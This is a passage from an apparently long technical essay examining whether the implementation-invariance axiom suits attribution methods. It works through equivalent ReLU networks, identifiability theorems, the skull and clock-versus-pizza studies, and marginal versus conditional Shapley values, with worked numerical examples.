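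For example, they cite Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to imitate another model's predictions while producing different attention maps. An attention map shows how strongly a model weights each word. Under the Model Assumption, this result is evidence that attention maps are unfaithful. But if models can imitate each other through different steps, the result is inconclusive until someone checks whether these models' internal computations are similar.

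The test is also stricter than the axiom if we take "decisions" literally. Suppose two networks each approve a loan whenever its score is positive, and one always gives twice the score of the other. They make the same decisions, but integrated gradients gives one network attributions twice as large as the other's, so integrated gradients would fail the test as well.

Jacovi and Goldberg present the Model Assumption as part of the field's working definition of faithfulness and leave its validity to future work. They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation leaves something out, so they ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is. The share of matching interventions in the GPT-2 experiment is one such measure.

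### Why depending on structure is not enough

If an explanation has to distinguish between P and Q, a method that violates the axiom might seem better suited. LRP uses the network's structure, so we can test it on P and Q. Both networks can compute each maximum as max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y. In a third network, "P rewired", we compute the outer maximum as ReLU(y − x) + x instead. In the table, m is max(a, b), n is max(b, c), and the input is again (2, 5, 3).

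| Network | Compared first | Outer maximum | LRP, z-rule | LRP, γ-rule with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | a and b | ReLU(m − c) + c | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 2.86, 2.14) |
| P rewired | a and b | ReLU(c − m) + m | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 5, 0) |
| Q | b and c | ReLU(a − n) + n | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 2.86, 2.14) |

The z-rule gives all three networks the same attributions, as it does for equivalent ReLU networks without biases. The γ-rule gives P and Q the same attributions, but it gives different ones to P and its rewired version, which compare the same numbers in the same order. Its attributions here depend on which number the network subtracts from which, not on the order of comparison.

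This one input is enough to show that a method can depend on the structure without describing the computation. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues made a more general criticism of attribution methods, including LRP. These methods give each part of a network a single number, which doesn't show which parts the network combines with which. In the addition example, an attribution could show how much the neurons that hold x + y contribute to the total, but not that the network computed their value from x and y. A different propagation rule would still produce one number per part, so it would have the same limitation.

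### The reply from equal behaviour

A defender of the axiom can reply that P and Q behave identically because their outputs agree on every input. The outputs of 3 and 2 come from setting the inner maximum to 0, which users of P or Q cannot do. That change produces networks that compute other functions, which the explanation was not meant to cover. As with the retrained loan-scoring network, replacing P with Q would make no difference to anyone who receives the outputs.

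This reply is convincing as long as the network doesn't change. But engineers edit networks and train them further, and networks that computed the same function before such a change may compute different functions afterwards.

The networks f and g, which differ only in the location of their bias, are an example. With a variable bias β in place of −1, they are

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) + β − ReLU(x₂) )

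g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ + β) − ReLU(x₂) )

Suppose an engineer makes the same change to the bias in both networks.

| Bias β | f at (3, 1) | g at (3, 1) | f at (−5, 0) | g at (−5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (original) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The networks give the same output for every input when the bias is zero or less. With a bias of +1, they differ whenever x₁ is negative and x₂ is below 1. At (−5, 0), f turns −5 into 0 and then adds 1, which gives 1. In g, the hidden neuron adds 1 to −5 and outputs 0 because the sum is negative.

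Integrated gradients distinguishes the two networks after the edit. With the baseline (0, 0), where both edited networks output 1, the attributions at (−5, 0) are (0, 0) for f and (−1, 0) for g. But before the edit, the two networks had the same attributions for every input and baseline, so the engineer could not have used them to foresee this difference. She has to know where the bias is to predict the effect of the edit.

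### What further training can show

Further training can also make the two networks behave differently. Training changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, and this derivative depends on the internal values. The derivative for the weight from x₁'s hidden neuron to the output neuron equals the hidden neuron's activity whenever the outer ReLU is on. At (3, 1), that activity is 3 in f and 2 in g.

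Suppose a training step raises the output at (3, 1) by changing only this weight, adding 0.1 times the derivative to it. The table also includes the rescaled version of f, with one weight doubled and the next halved.

| Network | Activity of the hidden neuron | Weight before and after | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 3 | 1, then 1.3 | 1, then 1.9 |
| g | 2 | 1, then 1.2 | 1, then 1.4 |
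| f rescaled | 6 | 0.5, then 1.1 | 1, then 4.6 |

The three networks computed the same function before the training step, but no two of them do after it. So networks that behave identically now can behave differently after training on the same example.

But the last row also weakens the case for mechanistic explanations. Rescaling does not change the network's algorithm, yet after one training step f and its rescaled version are further apart than f and g. Causal abstraction would not predict this, because the map from neurons to variables can absorb the factor of 2, so the same algorithm describes both versions. To predict the effects of training, an engineer needs details that an algorithmic explanation also leaves out.

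In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied larger networks and showed that two trained models rely on different mechanisms if there is no linear connection between them. Researchers test for a linear connection by mixing the models' weights in gradually changing proportions and checking whether every mixture still performs well.

f and g are linearly connected. A mixture with a share t of g has a bias of −t on the hidden neuron and −(1 − t) on the output neuron. If x₁ is at least 1, the two biases together subtract 1. If x₁ is below 1, the input to the outer ReLU is never positive. So every mixture computes the same function as f and g. This is consistent with the result of Lubana and colleagues, which allows no conclusion when a connection exists.

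Their definition of a mechanism also differs from the one in causal abstraction. They count two models as mechanistically similar if the same transformations of the input leave the models' outputs unchanged. This depends only on the function, so by their definition f and g have the same mechanism, and so do P and Q. Their findings therefore concern models that may give the same outputs on ordinary data but different outputs on altered inputs. Two image classifiers could give the same labels to ordinary photographs of cows, although one relies on the animal and the other on the grass behind it.

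Lubana and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a new dataset, can fail to change its mechanism, so a model that relied on a misleading cue such as the grass may still rely on it afterwards. They developed a different kind of fine-tuning to remove this reliance and tested it on synthetic datasets. These results give engineers a practical reason to find out what a model relies on before they retrain it, but don't show that they need a method that violates implementation invariance. The two cow classifiers compute different functions, so integrated gradients could in principle reveal which one uses the grass.

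## Do networks with equal outputs compute in the same way?

The networks f and g, which have their bias in different places, and P and Q, which compare three numbers in a different order, were constructed as examples. If such pairs hardly ever occurred without being constructed, there would be less reason to require that an explanation follow the internal computation, because knowing the function would usually be enough to know the steps.

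Theorems about when a network's outputs determine its weights assume that two networks have exactly equal outputs, either on every input or throughout some region. Experimenters have looked inside networks that do the same task, but those networks either give the same answers only on a finite list of inputs or have outputs that are close but not equal.

### When the outputs determine the weights

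Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, ask whether a network's function determines its architecture, weights and biases. The answer depends partly on the nonlinear function that the neurons apply.

Some of the oldest results are for networks that use tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can flip the signs of a hidden neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's output. We can also reorder the neurons within a hidden layer. A network is minimal if no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer have equal outputs on every input, they can differ only by these sign flips and reorderings.

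The proof uses the fact that no tanh neuron's output equals a weighted sum of the other neurons' outputs plus a constant, provided that no neuron is constant and no two receive the same value up to sign.

A minimal network with ten hidden neurons has 10! × 2¹⁰ (about 3.7 billion) versions of this kind. Their weights differ, but an account of the computation would be the same for all of them, apart from the neurons' labels and signs.

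Fefferman and Markel (1994), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, extended the result to tanh networks with many layers. Under their theorem's conditions, two networks with equal outputs must also have the same number of layers and neurons. The conditions are that no weight or bias is zero, that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and that certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. Randomly drawn weights almost surely meet these conditions. Typical tanh networks that give the same output on every input therefore also match neuron by neuron, so the objection to implementation invariance has no exact examples among them.

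### A ReLU network with two hidden neurons

ReLU networks allow more variety. Take this network with one input and two hidden neurons:

D(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(5 − x)

The network outputs 4 everywhere between 1 and 5, and outside that range the output rises by 1 for each unit of distance from it. We can reorder its neurons, as with tanh. Flipping signs would change the function, but we can rescale a neuron, as we did with f. Both neurons have a bias, so when we rescale one, we have to multiply its bias by the same number as its incoming weights, according to the rule in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026).

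But there is also a network that we cannot get from D by reordering and rescaling:

E(x) = ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x − 5) + 4

| Network | First hidden neuron at x = 2 | Second hidden neuron at x = 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| D reordered | 3 | 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| D with the first neuron rescaled by 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.1 × 10 + 3 = 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 |

D and E give the same output for every input. D adds how far x is above 1 to how far it is below 5, while E adds 4 to how far x is outside the range from 1 to 5. Within that range, both hidden neurons are on in D and off in E. Both networks are minimal, because the function has two corners and each hidden neuron can make only one. Sussmann's result therefore does not apply to ReLU networks in its original form.

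It fails because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so a ReLU neuron and its mirror image differ by a straight line. In D and E, the weights happen to make the straight lines from the two neurons cancel, leaving only the constant 4. If we change the second outgoing weight in D from 1 to 2, the lines no longer cancel, and the only other two-neuron networks that compute the same function as the changed network are reordered or rescaled versions of it.

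### Deeper ReLU networks

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved a uniqueness theorem for deeper networks. It applies to architectures with one output in which no layer is wider than the one before it and every hidden layer has at least two neurons. For each such architecture, there is a network for which any other network with the same architecture and outputs must have the same weights up to reordering and rescaling, leaving aside some degenerate cases. The outputs need to agree only on a bounded region of the input space.

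The proof uses the folds in the function. With two inputs, a ReLU network's output is a surface of flat pieces that meet along folds. A neuron in the first hidden layer makes a straight fold where it switches on. A neuron in the second hidden layer makes a fold that can bend where it crosses a first-layer fold, because the values it receives change slope there. We can therefore use the bends to tell which folds come from earlier layers. Once we know the first-layer folds, we know the first layer's weights up to reordering and rescaling, and we can repeat the argument for the next layer. Phuong and Lampert construct a network with enough bends for this to work for every layer.

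Without enough bends, you can't tell from the outputs which layer made a fold, as with f and g. Their function has a fold along the line x₁ = 1 wherever x₂ is negative. In f the output neuron makes this fold, because its input changes from negative to positive there, while in g the hidden neuron for x₁ makes it. The theorem doesn't apply to f and g because some of their weights are zero and one of their layers has only a single ReLU.

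The theorem guarantees one such network per architecture but doesn't establish how common they are. In *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) define a hidden symmetry as any change to the weights, other than reordering and rescaling, that leaves the function the same. They prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, a randomly chosen network has a nonzero chance of having no hidden symmetries. But in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Kording (2019) show that the chance of having some is also nonzero. In experiments on networks with random weights, Grigsby and colleagues found that hidden symmetries become more common as networks get deeper, and rarer as layers get wider or the number of inputs grows.

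Some hidden symmetries don't change how a network computes. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives only values of zero or more, so if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it is off on every input. For a neuron with two incoming weights and a bias, each with a random sign, the chance of this is one in eight. We can then change its weights slightly without any effect, but nobody would say that the network now computes its output differently.

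### Spare neurons and different architectures

If a network has more neurons than its function requires, its weights can vary in still more ways without changing the outputs. Fefferman and Markel mention the simplest case, in which two neurons always have the same value, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. For instance, we can replace the first neuron of D with two copies whose outgoing weights are 0.3 and 0.7, or 5 and −4. A neuron whose outgoing weight is zero can compute anything without affecting the output. In these cases the outputs cannot determine the weights, even in a tanh network.

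Most of these theorems do not apply if the architectures differ. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) distinguishes equivalence within one architecture from equivalence across architectures, which matters when engineers prune or compress a network. An engineer can make a network deeper without changing its outputs, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) allows an extra layer to pass any value through unchanged. Canonization, the rewriting step that can precede LRP, also produces a network with a different architecture and the same outputs.

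Exactly equivalent networks occur in practice, but usually because someone has rewritten one network into another. Separate training runs rarely end at exactly the same function. Phuong and Lampert point out that even if few networks have exactly the same outputs as a given one, disproportionately more may match it to within a small error. Their theorem doesn't cover approximate equivalence, which is the usual case for trained networks.

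### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks with nearly equal outputs can have very different hidden neurons. Each network in the study draws a single picture. Its inputs are a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can see everything it does by displaying those values as a picture.

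One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then altered and recombined the parents' networks to make the next generation. There was no target picture, and users often continued from one another's results. One picture they found this way was a skull.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would produce the same internals. They rewrote the evolved skull network, which had irregular connections, as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to match the evolved network's outputs by gradient descent. Because the architectures match, training could have reached the evolved solution. Training ran for 100,000 steps on an image of 256 by 256 pixels,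 which gives 65,536 inputs. They repeated the experiment with images of a butterfly and an apple.

They describe the two skulls as "effectively identical" and show training curves in which the error becomes very small, but they do not state the remaining error in the text. So the two networks are nearly equal on a grid of pixels, but not functionally equivalent as the axiom requires. Comparing pictures is also a weaker test than comparing outputs, because the program that displays the picture ignores whole-number differences in hue and the sign of the brightness value. For example, it shows the same colour for brightness values of −0.5 and 0.5.

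The hidden neurons look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output shows this symmetry. Its neurons show irregular, finely detailed patchworks that combine into a symmetrical skull only at the output. For the butterfly, the trained network encodes the left and right wings separately. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation and the evolved network's a unified factored one.

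Kumar and colleagues also changed single weights gradually and watched how the picture changed. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swings the stem from side to side. They report that changing any weight in the trained skull network produces meaningless distortions. They selected the examples they published, but also released the complete set.

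Reordering the neurons could not cause this difference, because it would only change which weight opens the mouth. Rescaling, where it applies, could not cause it either, because it would change how quickly the mouth opens as the weight changes, but not the sequence of pictures. So the two networks differ by more than the symmetries in the theorems. But nobody has described the algorithm that either network uses, or tested a proposed algorithm by changing the neurons' values. The sweeps compare each network with others whose weights differ slightly, so they are evidence about what each network could easily become as much as about what it computes now.

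### Objections to the skull comparison

Kumar and colleagues found similar disorder when they repeated the training with ReLU networks. They ran this test because the original networks mix sines, Gaussians and other functions in the same layer, which may make them unrepresentative.

The trained network could still be well organised in combinations of neurons, which displaying one neuron at a time would not reveal. To check this, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most. These looked slightly more orderly than the single neurons, but far less orderly than the evolved network. Because many other combinations remained untested, the researchers also changed groups of weights in random directions. The evolved network's skull image still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained network's still became distorted. This makes hidden organisation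 less likely but does not rule it out.

Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the difference. Kumar and colleagues point to the order in which features appeared. The evolved skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later changes built on the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment that used NEAT with the finished picture as a fixed target. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that having a fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm.

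*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) is the closest thing to an independent critique. Do, Shah and colleagues think the wiring matters. They kept the evolved network's sparse connections, randomised the remaining weights and trained it with Adam, a common form of gradient descent. Some hidden neurons became symmetrical, but the result was fragile and the network never became as organised as the evolved one. Kumar and colleagues had also tried training the original sparse architecture, but none of their three runs reproduced the skull.

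Do and colleagues also started from ordinary dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons were visibly more symmetrical. To measure the effect, they changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model to judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while removing near-duplicates always scored above 0. The best depth was different for each picture.

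These experiments weaken the claim that gradient descent by itself produces disorder. They also add evidence that networks with nearly equal outputs can differ internally, because depth, wiring and pruning all changed the hidden neurons of networks trained on the same picture. Do and colleagues also argue that as layers get wider, the share of orderly solutions among all the weight settings that fit the picture shrinks toward zero. By their formula, this holds for networks with three or more layers.

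All of this depends on people or a model judging pictures, but a later experiment measured a difference numerically. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Lehman and Stanley, who also co-authored the skull paper, trained skull networks on only one part of the picture, first to open the mouth and then to close it. After 30 rounds, the rest of the face was largely intact in the evolved network but badly damaged in the conventionally trained one. When the new target was an X painted on one side of the skull, all the networks did badly, so the evolved network's advantage was limited to changes that suited its organisation.

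In another test, they gave the evolved networks spare neurons whose outgoing weights were so close to zero that the pictures stayed the same. The more neurons they added, the more of the picture the network lost in later training. So neurons that have almost no effect on the output can still change how a network responds to training.

Lehman and Stanley also built a network by hand that computes the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is exact for every x. Networks trained on examples from a limited interval closely match |x| only within that interval, so their internal difference from the hand-built network would show up in the outputs for inputs outside it.

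### The clock and the pizza

The skull networks perform a task that is easy to look at but hard to describe as an algorithm. Modular addition is easier to describe because its steps have simple formulas. It is addition on a dial, so on a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that add two numbers, a and b, on a dial with 59 positions. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can check every one.

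Other researchers had already found that a transformer can solve this task by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. They found that some networks use a different one, the pizza algorithm, which also places the numbers around a circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

On a dial with 12 equal steps, each step is 30 degrees. To add 2 and 5 on this dial, we represent them as angles of 60 and 150 degrees.

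- The clock algorithm adds the angles and gets 210 degrees, which is the position of 7.
- The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two points. This lies inside the circle in the direction of 105 degrees, half of 210. Doubling the angle gives 210 again.

Adding angles requires the network to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. An ordinary attention layer can do this because it multiplies its values by weights that also depend on the input. The pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, which ReLUs can compute. Zhong and colleagues therefore expected it to be more common in networks that cannot easily multiply, and they found it in transformers whose attention weights are constant.

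*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out a gap in the account of the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues listed the outputs of one part of the network for all possible inputs, which established that it doubles the angle but not how. Their account of the network's internal steps therefore treated this step purely as a function. The 2024 paper describes the part as performing a form of numerical integration, the approximation of an integral by a sum.

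### How equal the outputs are

Networks of both kinds give a score to each possible answer c, and the highest score wins. *Modular addition without black-boxes* sets out the formulas. For a single circle, with w as the angle of one step, they are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, but the pizza score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. For 2 and 5 on the dial of 12, this factor is 0.71, so the correct answer scores 1 with the clock and 0.71 with the pizza. The numbers 0 and 6 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The factor is therefore zero, and the pizza gives every answer the same score.

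Networks avoid this problem by using several circles at once, each with a different k, which sets how many steps apart consecutive numbers are. With 59 numbers, 0 and 29 are almost opposite each other when k = 1, and the factor is 0.03. When k = 2, they are almost at the same point, and the factor is over 0.99. Adding the scores from several circles therefore still gives the right answer.

A clock network and a pizza network can thus give the same answers to all 3,481 problems and still have different scores, so they are equal on this finite task only if the output is the chosen answer rather than the score. Attribution methods usually explain a score, so implementation invariance doesn't require the two networks to receive the same attributions, and a researcher could tell them apart from their scores alone. They are therefore a weaker example against the axiom than P and Q, although a more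 realistic one, because both algorithms arose in training.

### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network use the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4, it must be 7. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and 7 is the only number in both cosets.

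Since 59 is prime, it has no exact cosets of this kind, but a circle with a larger step has approximate ones. With k = 15, the numbers go once around the circle every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 steps, so numbers 4 apart land at almost the same point. The paper examines a group of neurons with this frequency in one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks. A neuron in this group that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Groups of neurons in a clock network show the same kind of pattern.

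One such group cannot determine the answer by itself. With k = 15, an answer that is wrong by 4 scores 0.99, almost as much as the correct one. But with k = 7 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network combines several approximate cosets so that only one answer has a high total.

On this view, two networks use the same algorithm if both have groups of neurons that each narrow the answer to an approximate coset, and both combine the groups in the same way. It does not matter whether a group finds its coset by multiplying or by averaging. The paper refers to the "low level differences" between pizzas and clocks, so this view is compatible with what Zhong and colleagues observed.

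The formulas make this agreement less surprising. The extra factor in the pizza score does not depend on c, so on any one circle the clock and the pizza rank the answers in the same order, except where the factor is zero. They differ only in how much weight each circle gets for a given pair of numbers. A description therefore fits both networks if it leaves out these weights and the steps that lead to each circle's score. P and Q also have the same algorithm if we describe them just as loosely, as taking the larger of two numbers twice.

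## On which inputs must the outputs be equal?

Implementation invariance applies only to networks whose outputs are equal on every possible input, which excludes the clock and pizza networks and the two skull networks. But users see outputs only on data, such as photographs or loan applications, which make up a tiny part of the input space. Two models can therefore look identical to all their users and still get different attributions from a method that satisfies the axiom.

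### Models that agree on all the data

Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement in two columns, so x₁ = x₂ in every example. One model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂. Their outputs are equal on every example, but at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the attributions (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. This does not violate the axiom, because the models differ on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data.

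Every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) satisfies x₁ = x₂, so the path never leaves the data. The difference comes from the gradients. The partial derivative with respect to x₁ measures what happens when x₁ moves and x₂ stays fixed, and in the data the two always move together. The data therefore determine only the sum of the two partial derivatives. For any number c, the model

(1 + c)x₁ − cx₂

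agrees with x₁ on all the data, and its attributions at (1, 1) are 1 + c and −c. With c = 99, they are 100 and −99.

Two models have the same integrated gradients at a given input if their outputs are equal at every point close to the line from the baseline to the input, including points slightly off the line in any direction. The outputs can differ elsewhere.

Exact copies of a feature are rare in practice, but the problem also arises when features are strongly correlated. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, which we illustrate here with our own numbers. If x₁ and x₂ are each the same quantity plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001, the outputs of the model 100(x₁ − x₂) on the data have a standard deviation of only about 0.014. But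 at an input near (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the model's integrated gradients are close to 100 and −100. In the original example, the factor multiplying x₁ − x₂ grows as the noise shrinks, so the outputs approach zero while the attributions increase without limit.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have debated this problem mostly in terms of Shapley values. The version they discuss compares the model's output with its average output over the data, rather than with its output at a fixed baseline. It needs a rule for what the model outputs when only some features are known. The marginal rule (also called interventional) fills in the unknown features with values from random examples, whether or not those examples match the known features. The conditional rule (also called observational) uses only examples that match.

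In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider a model that outputs x₁, on data where (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common. The model's average output is ½. At (1, 1), knowing x₁ raises the expected output to 1 under both rules. Knowing x₂ also raises it to 1 under the conditional rule, because every example with x₂ = 1 has x₁ = 1, but leaves it at ½ under the marginal rule. Computing the marginal value requires running the model on (0, 1), an input that never occurs in the data.

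| Attributions at (1, 1) | Model x₁ | Model x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley value, marginal | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Shapley value, conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The conditional rule gives equal attributions to models that agree on the data, which is more than implementation invariance requires. To do this, it gives x₂ credit in a model that ignores x₂, which violates dummy. If a method's attributions add up to the change in output (completeness), it cannot both satisfy dummy and give equal attributions to all models that agree on the data. Dummy gives x₂ nothing in the first model and x₁ nothing in the second, so the whole change must go to x₁ in the first and to x₂ in the second.

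Janzing and colleagues think the conditional rule is a mistake. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output and ask what would happen if someone set one of them by hand. Setting x₂ by hand does not change x₁, however closely the two are related in the world, so this approach leads to the marginal rule. The original SHAP paper proposed the conditional rule and used the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal rule is the correct one, and they warn other researchers against "improving" the approximation.

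Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so her explanation should be true to the model. An explanation for a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response should be true to the data, because she cares little about the particular model.

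For the loan case, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the average in that order, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The fall was much larger with the marginal ranking. This is unsurprising because in a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the amount the output changes when that feature is set to its average. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without affecting the others.

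For the biology case, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. But replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, improved the marginal ranking about as much. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas one step of the conditional calculation took six hours.

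Giving credit to unused features can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index got a nonzero conditional attribution although the model did not use it. An auditor could use the same method to look for a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, that a lender had removed from its model while keeping features that correlate with it.

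### The debate since 2020

Miroshnikov and colleagues also proved that, for any two models, the root-mean-square difference between their conditional Shapley values over the data is never larger than that between their outputs. Marginal values have no such guarantee when features depend strongly on one another. American law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. If a lender regularly retrains its model and bases those reasons on marginal values, the reasons could change even if the decisions hardly did.

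But the guarantee holds only on average. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, show that conditional values can also depend heavily on how a model behaves where data are scarce. Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If no two applicants have the same income, an applicant's income identifies her record and therefore the model's output. When this is true of every feature, the simplest estimate gives all features equal credit, whatever the model computes. Yeh and colleagues propose a rule that uses both the model's output and how common an input is.

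*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) formally requires this kind of robustness, meaning that changing a model outside the data should not change its Shapley values much. This resembles implementation invariance, but with models compared only on the data instead of on all inputs. But the models x₁ and x₂ differ only outside the data, so a method that meets the requirement can't satisfy both dummy and completeness.

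Researchers have not settled on one rule, and two papers from February 2026 disagree about which is the usual one. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the marginal rule dominates recent work and the most common software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional rule as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defends the conditional rule for identifying which features carry information about a prediction. In the study behind *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts found explanations clearest when they came from a variant that fills in every unknown feature independently, although this variant produces even more impossible inputs than the ordinary marginal rule.

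*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the supporters of each rule. Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management, favor the conditional rule and object that marginal values can be implausibly large for highly correlated features. The attributions of 100 and −100 above are an example. Whether they are wrong depends on what the user wants to know. They correctly describe the model 100(x₁ − x₂), which would output 100 if someone entered 1 and 0 by mistake, but they are useless to someone who wants to know what the two measurements reveal about the world.

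### Points between the baseline and the input

When x₁ = x₂, the path stays on the data, and only the gradients depend on the network's outputs elsewhere. In most applications, the path leaves the data.

This is clearest for text, because a language model represents each word by a vector from a fixed list, so the inputs that users can produce are isolated points. Sundararajan and colleagues defend their all-zero baseline, which matches no word, by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. But the points on the path from zero to a word's vector generally match no word either, so two language models could give equal outputs for every possible text and still behave differently along that path.

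Suppose a text has two words, and each enters the network as 0 or 1. The functions x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ agree on all four possible texts. With baseline (0, 0), the integrated gradients at (1, 1) are ½ and ½ for x₁x₂, but ⅔ and ⅓ for x₁²x₂. The Shapley value with the same baseline gives ½ and ½ for both functions, because it uses only the outputs for the four texts. With real word vectors and an all-zeros baseline, the Shapley value would lose this advantage, because it would also use outputs for inputs in which some words are replaced by zero vectors, which don't represent words.

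With a black baseline, the path consists of darkened copies of the photograph. As in the brightness experiment, the largest gradients come from very dark copies, which are probably rare in the training data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) finds the same pattern in a later version of Inception. If the baseline is another photograph, the path consists of blends that look like double exposures. Retraining a network could change how it treats such pictures, and therefore the heat maps, without changing its labels for ordinary photographs.

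### How the baseline decides the result

The baseline determines which of these points the method visits. It also affects the result directly, because integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's change from its baseline value. A feature that has its baseline value gets zero attribution, however much the model depends on it. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution for the label "killer whale". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar is 0. If the baseline were also 0, blood sugar would get no attribution, although that level would be fatal.

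The article compares several alternative baselines. One is the image that differs most from the photograph at each pixel, but that image contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it doesn't represent the photograph's absence. A blurred copy avoids this problem but gives more credit to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise can match some pixels by chance. A method called expected gradients averages over many baselines, such as photographs from the training data, but it needs more computation to converge.

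The article compares these baselines by removing the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 photographs and measuring how far the network's score falls. Training photographs and uniform noise did well on this test. When the test removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map. The article does not name a best baseline. It also notes that removing pixels creates inputs unlike the training data, the same weakness it finds in the paths.

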